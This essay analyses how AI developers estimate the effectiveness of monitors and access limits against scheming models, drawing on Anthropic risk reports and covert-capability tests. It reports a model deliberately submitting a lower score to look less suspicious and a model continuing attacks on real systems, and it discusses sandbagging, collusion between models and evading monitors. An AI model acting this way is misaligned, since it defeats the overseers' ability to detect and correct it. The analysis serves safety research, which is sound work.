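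OpenAI notes that monitoring also depends on how much a model writes about its intentions. A replay reuses the agents' reasoning from July. A later model might do the same things but write less about why, and the monitors that caught the July agents in 30 minutes might take much longer to catch it, or miss it entirely.

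## How can effectiveness be estimated without a known scheming model to test?

No developer has a model it knows to be scheming, so none can directly measure a safeguard's conditional effectiveness, e. Developers instead estimate e from what their models seem able to do, especially whether a model could hide harmful aims if it had them.

### Two judgements from one set of tests

In April 2026, Anthropic separately assessed whether Claude Mythos Preview would attempt serious harm and whether an attempt would succeed, then combined the two answers qualitatively. To assess whether the model would attempt harm, it used the alignment audit, early use by its own staff, checks on training, and experience with earlier models. To assess whether an attempt would succeed, it used the design, coverage and test results of its monitoring and security. It used tests of covert capability for both.

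If a model can't keep a secret, the audit would probably have exposed any harmful aims, and the monitors would probably catch any attempt to act on them. Both conclusions are weaker if the tests of whether it can keep a secret are wrong.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is misaligned. Its tests suggest that the model is bad at hiding things, and the developer is 90% confident that the tests are right. All the figures here are invented.

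| | Tests right | Tests wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's confidence | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that a misaligned model passes the audit | 5% | 90% |
| Chance that it then gets past the monitor and does serious harm | 10% | 80% |

Assume that misalignment is equally likely in both columns, and that without the monitor every misaligned model that passed the audit would do serious harm. The chance that the model is misaligned, passes the audit and does serious harm is then

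10% × (0.9 × 5% × 10% + 0.1 × 90% × 80%) = 0.77%

If the developer averaged the audit's figures and the monitor's figures separately, then multiplied the two averages, it would get only 0.23%. About 94% of the true figure comes from the 10% chance that the tests are wrong. A better monitor for models that are bad at hiding would therefore hardly change the result, but better evidence about covert capability could change it a lot.

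The developer should also be much less confident in its tests when it estimates e. A misaligned model that hides well is 18 times as likely to pass the audit as one that hides badly. So if the model is misaligned and has passed, the chance that it hides badly falls from 90% to 33%. The monitor's e is then 0.33 × 0.9 + 0.67 × 0.2, or about 0.43, compared with 0.83 if the developer had used its original 90%.

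thezvi makes a related point about Anthropic's August report, arguing that awareness of being tested undermines audits much more if the model really is dangerously misaligned. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts in the report that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities.

### What a clean record is worth

With the figures above, a clean audit lowers the chance of misalignment from 10% to 0.6% if a misaligned model would be bad at hiding its misalignment, but only to 9.1% if it would be good at hiding it.

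The same reasoning applies to a model's record after deployment. Anthropic believes that earlier Claude models could not have hidden coherent harmful aims across such extensive use, some of it high-stakes. It saw no signs of such aims, so it concluded that its training methods tend not to produce them and that a similar new model probably wouldn't have them either.

This argument becomes weaker as the new model becomes less like the old ones. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic cautioned that the argument could not clear all future models in advance. In April it gave the argument less weight, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between previous releases. Small jumps could cause a problem too, because if each model were slightly better at hiding than the one before, every comparison might look reassuring until the latest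 model was good enough to hide and its predecessors' records were no longer much evidence about it.

Developers could once also take reassurance from models' unreliability at difficult work of any kind. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on Claude Opus 4 described clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. By April 2026, Mythos Preview could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. Anthropic thought it might be able to do everything the six routes to serious harm required if it had enough computing time, no monitoring, and chances to retry after failing. Anthropic therefore stopped relying on the model's general weakness and relied mostly on its limited ability to act covertly and reliably. An error in the tests of that ability would now matter more than it did in 2025.

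### Measuring the ability to hide

Google DeepMind researchers published an early set of such tests in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al.). Five test whether a model can reason about oversight and get around it, and eleven test whether it can reason about itself and its deployment. The researchers argued that a model that failed these tests would almost certainly be unable to cause severe harm by scheming. None of the leading models they tested reached a level that concerned them, but those models are now well out of date.

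Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for three abilities: reasoning without writing its thoughts down, keeping secrets, and choosing good moments to act.

Anthropic tested whether the model was storing useful information in its exact choice of words by replacing its written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model did just as well, so it wasn't. Anthropic believes the model also gains a little from meaningless filler, such as a string of numbers, in place of written reasoning. The model can apparently do some extra calculation while it processes the filler, but almost none in which one step builds on another.

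The main tests of secrecy give the model an ordinary task and a secret one. In SHADE-Arena runs with long written reasoning, Mythos Preview completed the secret task undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. On Minimal-LinuxBench, which Anthropic considers closer to its internal use, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than its predecessor, depending on the setting.

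Whether 3.8% is low enough depends on how many undetected successes a plan needs. If each had an independent 3.8% chance, a plan that needed one would work about once in 26 attempts, and a plan that needed five about once in 13 million. An average across tasks could also understate the danger from a model that can choose which tasks to attempt. When Anthropic told Mythos Preview to attempt only secret tasks it was confident of completing undetected, the most successful wording of the instruction led it to attempt one SHADE-Arena task, where it succeeded about 35% of the time. But the same wording lowered its success rate on Minimal-LinuxBench. Anthropic suggests that the SHADE-Arena result was a coincidence, or that a model can judge its chances more easily in SHADE-Arena.

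The tests may also make hiding look harder than it is. The secret is in the model's instructions, so it has to avoid mentioning something it has just read. A schemer's aims would come from its training and might be easier to leave unsaid. Anthropic suggests that a better test would be to train a model to have a hidden goal and then watch it do ordinary work. Training the model directly to beat a monitor would be simpler, but Anthropic thinks this would make the model unrealistically good at evading it.

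### A schemer could fail on purpose

A high score on a test of hiding things is good evidence that a model can do so, at least in that kind of test, because a model can't pretend to be better at hiding than it is. A low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or that it is sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it can).

The test could be accurate for most models and still fail for schemers. Suppose 100 models are all good at hiding, and five of them are schemers. The test reveals this ability in 90% of the other 95 models but in only 20% of the schemers. It then identifies 86.5% of the models that hide well but misses four of the five schemers.

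A misaligned model has more reason to sandbag on a secrecy test than in ordinary work. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unlikely to fake unreliability, partly because staff would then use it less widely and give it less access. Failing a secrecy test would instead make the developer more willing to trust the model. Anthropic also noted that it had trained Opus 4 hard to perform better, which would make deliberate underperformance difficult. It doesn't train its models to win secrecy tests, so this second argument doesn't apply to them either.

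Anthropic still thought it unlikely that Mythos Preview was sandbagging, because scores on the secret tasks had risen plausibly from one generation of models to the next. To fit that pattern, a sandbagging model would have needed to do somewhat better than its predecessors without doing suspiciously well, and Anthropic doubted that it could plan this without writing any of it down.

This argument partly assumes what the tests are supposed to show, because a model that can hide its reasoning could also hide a decision to sandbag. It isn't completely circular, because the limits on unwritten reasoning were measured mainly on mathematics problems, where a model has less reason to fail deliberately. But those limits mostly rule out complicated plans, and a model might not need a plan to reveal a secret it could have kept, even if it might need one to match a trend across several generations.

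Mythos Preview's scores also didn't all follow the trend. It did worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret and at performing an action at a specified low rate. Anthropic called this surprising but found ordinary explanations. Mythos Preview was easier to fool when the tester wrote the beginning of its reply, a weakness it shared with the older Opus 4.5. In the low-rate test, all the models tended to reconsider when their own method called for the action, but Mythos Preview returned to its original plan much less often than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

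A transcript from another evaluation, a test of AI research skills, is harder to dismiss. Mythos Preview had several unfairly good answers to choose from and deliberately submitted one with a lower score so that it would look less suspicious. This shows that the model can lower a score to avoid suspicion, but not how often it sandbags.

Anthropic also tested a version of Mythos Preview trained to comply with harmful requests, and it did slightly worse on the secret tasks. The original's low scores were therefore probably not due to reluctance to cause harm. A schemer would have a different motive for failing, which this experiment couldn't remove. Anthropic was still moderately confident that sandbagging hadn't distorted its results, but less confident than for earlier models.

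Some misaligned behaviour may need no written reasoning. In its review of the pilot, METR (2025) disagreed with Anthropic mainly on this point, because it thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations wouldn't make obvious. METR considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

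### Evidence that doesn't depend on these tests

A high catch rate on model organisms is evidence only about models like the ones tested, but a miss can support a broader conclusion. Anthropic's audit missed a model that researchers had trained to evade audits, but not to avoid mentioning its behaviour elsewhere. The same audit would probably also miss a version that never mentioned it. The difficulty of building model organisms is also some evidence about p, the probability of misalignment. Anthropic pointed out in February that, in one case, researchers needed heavy-handed training to give a model a coherent harmful objective, and intensive further training to stop it from confessing. This suggests that small accidents in training are unlikely to produce a subtle schemer, although Anthropic had done most of this work on less capable models.

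Reviewing a random sample of transcripts can put an upper bound on how much harm a monitor misses. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts that the monitor didn't flag and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% are harmful. In a million such transcripts, there could still be up to 1,000 harmful ones, or 2,000 if the reviewers recognise only half of the harm they read. Random review is useful for finding widespread sandbagging, if reviewers can recognise it, but it has little chance of finding a single attempt to cause a catastrophe.

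Anthropic used a similar method to check whether its models were covering for each other. Claude models grade and monitor other Claude models, so a misaligned one might ignore another's bad behaviour. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, choosing a substantial minority of them at random or by other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. If 300 of the transcripts had been random and none had contained a miss, the researchers could have ruled out a miss rate above about 1%. That would be good evidence against general collusion, but not against collusion only when the stakes were high.

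Real incidents show what models do outside artificial tests, and developers can experiment with the records. After Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises, Anthropic edited the transcript of one incident to include stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 continued the attack, although it recognised that real harm was more likely, so a mistaken belief that the exercise was simulated can't fully explain its behaviour. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could test different changes. Known incidents give only a minimum for how often models misbehave, and they probably overrepresent cases in which the model didn't try to hide.

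The effectiveness of access limits depends much less on what the model knows. If a model can't reach a system, it can't damage it, however well the model keeps secrets. People can also test these limits without a schemer, because human testers who fully understand a restriction can try to break it and have no reason to fail on purpose. The results are most useful if the model is no more skilled than the testers.

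In April, Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls at Anthropic. But Anthropic had not designed its blocking measures specifically for the six routes to serious harm, and its protection of model weights (the files that make up a model) was meant to stop most non-government attackers. A highly capable model that already works inside the company could be harder to stop than a criminal trying to break in.

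Suppose the developer in the earlier example can use only one safeguard, either its monitor or a limit on access that would prevent 60% of the harm whether or not the model can hide. If it used its original 90% confidence, it would choose the monitor, because the monitor's e would appear to be 0.83. But if the model is misaligned and has passed the audit, the monitor's e is only 0.43, so the developer should choose the limit. The monitor would be better only if the chance that such a model is bad at hiding were above 57%.

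### From safety cases to risk reports

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues described how a developer could make a safety case that addresses the risk of scheming. The developer could argue that its model was unable to scheme, that the model was unable to do serious harm by scheming, or that safeguards would prevent such harm. Evidence that the model was aligned could support any of these arguments.

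*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's 2025 pilot as the first safety case from a leading developer to address misalignment risk. The pilot took six months and required information from hundreds of people. Bowman, who works at Anthropic, reported that the traditional approach of making separate arguments from capability, alignment and control had proved inadequate for current models, which could already do "a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. In the pilot, Anthropic relied on all three arguments together and warned that the risk could rise substantially if any one became much weaker.

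Anthropic included the same kind of assessment in its broader *Risk Report* (2026), which it published in February and planned to update every three to six months. Anthropic gave priority to sabotage that would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by something like half or more. This helps in interpreting the report's ratings, because even a "very low" risk of sabotage on that scale could matter.

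| Report | Main models | Rating | What Anthropic concluded about hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible | Not capable of reliably hiding its reasoning on complex tasks |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible | Very unlikely to be able to hide coherent harmful goals from the audit |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Moderate confidence that it couldn't evade the audit |
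| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 | Low | Unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |

Axios reported that Anthropic attributed its August change to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, the report's individual claims still implied that the risk was very low, but Anthropic chose "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain. The two explanations are compatible, since the incidents could have made Anthropic less sure of its reasoning without showing that any model had dangerous aims.

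Readers can't tell from the change of rating whether Anthropic's best estimate had changed. One developer might keep its best estimate at 0.1% but raise its upper bound on the risk from 0.5% to 3%. Another might raise its best estimate from 0.1% to 1%. Both could change their rating from "very low" to "low", but the first mainly needs better evidence, while the second probably needs better safeguards.

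Outside reviewers could help readers tell these cases apart. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report and saw the text Anthropic had removed from the public one. In its later review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but thought more analysis would improve some parts.

Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low in February, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the section didn't adequately support this conclusion. That risk is different from misalignment, but the disagreement shows that a review can be more than a formality. The August report had received no outside review when thezvi wrote about it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, had the authority to request one but had not done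 so.

### What a better report would include

A developer could publish separate estimates of e for different kinds of misaligned model and state what information it assumes each model has. The figures below are invented.

| Misaligned model | What it knows about the safeguards | Estimated e | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | Nothing | 0.7 to 0.95 | Model organisms, real incidents |
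| Harmful only in rare situations, with no attempt to hide | Nothing | 0.3 to 0.9 | Monitor tests, random review |
| Schemer | Nothing | 0.2 to 0.8 | Tests of covert capability |
| Schemer | The main gaps in monitoring | 0 to 0.3 | Human red-teaming, tests of access limits |

A single average could hide the last row completely. The table would also show how much the estimate for schemers depends on keeping the gaps secret.

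A safeguard's effectiveness also depends on how the model became misaligned. Anthropic's April report lists several possible origins, including a back door that someone plants in the training data and a model that deliberately produces harmless-looking data during training. Anthropic expects its checks on training data to show signs of the back door, but those checks could not detect the deceptive model. An average of their effectiveness across the two cases would therefore be inaccurate for both.

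Developers should also say when an estimate expires. Anthropic did this fairly well in its 2025 pilot, stating which conditions a later model had to meet for the report to cover it. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.1 met them but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. A fixed schedule is less useful, because a much more capable model could arrive a week after publication. The August report covered events only up to 15 July, about a month before it came out.

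A developer might decide that its estimates expire once a model completes 10% of secret tasks undetected. But a schemer could deliberately score below 10%. The developer should therefore add conditions that would be harder for the model to avoid, such as a large improvement in ordinary engineering work, or conditions that the model doesn't control, such as a major change to training or a leak of information about the monitors.

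Testing safeguards against threats their designers hadn't prepared for would also help. Anthropic's August report covered eight routes to serious harm, and thezvi argues that its answers would count for much more if Anthropic hadn't already been planning for those eight. After finishing its safeguards, a developer could ask outsiders to choose new routes, test the safeguards against them, and report those results separately.

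Publishing everything would make the safeguards easier to beat. Anthropic gives reviewers an unredacted version, which is a reasonable compromise if the reviewers can say publicly whether the redacted material supports the conclusion.

### Are the estimates too speculative to use?

Nobody has observed a confirmed scheming model in deployment, so a critic could fairly say that any estimate of a safeguard's effectiveness against one is a guess. A precise number might mislead people more than a vague word would. Anthropic's staff could not agree on a precise probability in 2025 because they didn't think they understood the routes to harm well enough.

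A developer that gives a model wide access and relies on a monitor to make this safe is acting as though the monitor's effectiveness, e, is high enough, even if its report gives no estimate. Stating a range for e lets others question that assumption and compare it with the effectiveness the decision requires.

Even a rough estimate can be enough to choose between options. In the earlier example, the developer only needed to know whether a misaligned model that had passed the audit had more or less than a 57% chance of being bad at hiding. People will disagree about that, but they can say what evidence would change their minds.

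Sometimes the range will be too wide to show whether a safeguard is good enough, as when it needs an e of at least 0.5 and the estimate for schemers is 0 to 0.8. The developer could then look for better evidence. It could also restrict access or delay deployment, since these options depend less on the model's ability to hide its scheming.

A more serious problem is that the developer who produces the range also wants to release the model. With a range of 0 to 0.8, the developer can justify almost any decision by choosing a convenient point. It could reduce this temptation by committing in advance to use the low end for irreversible harm, and by letting an outside reviewer set it.
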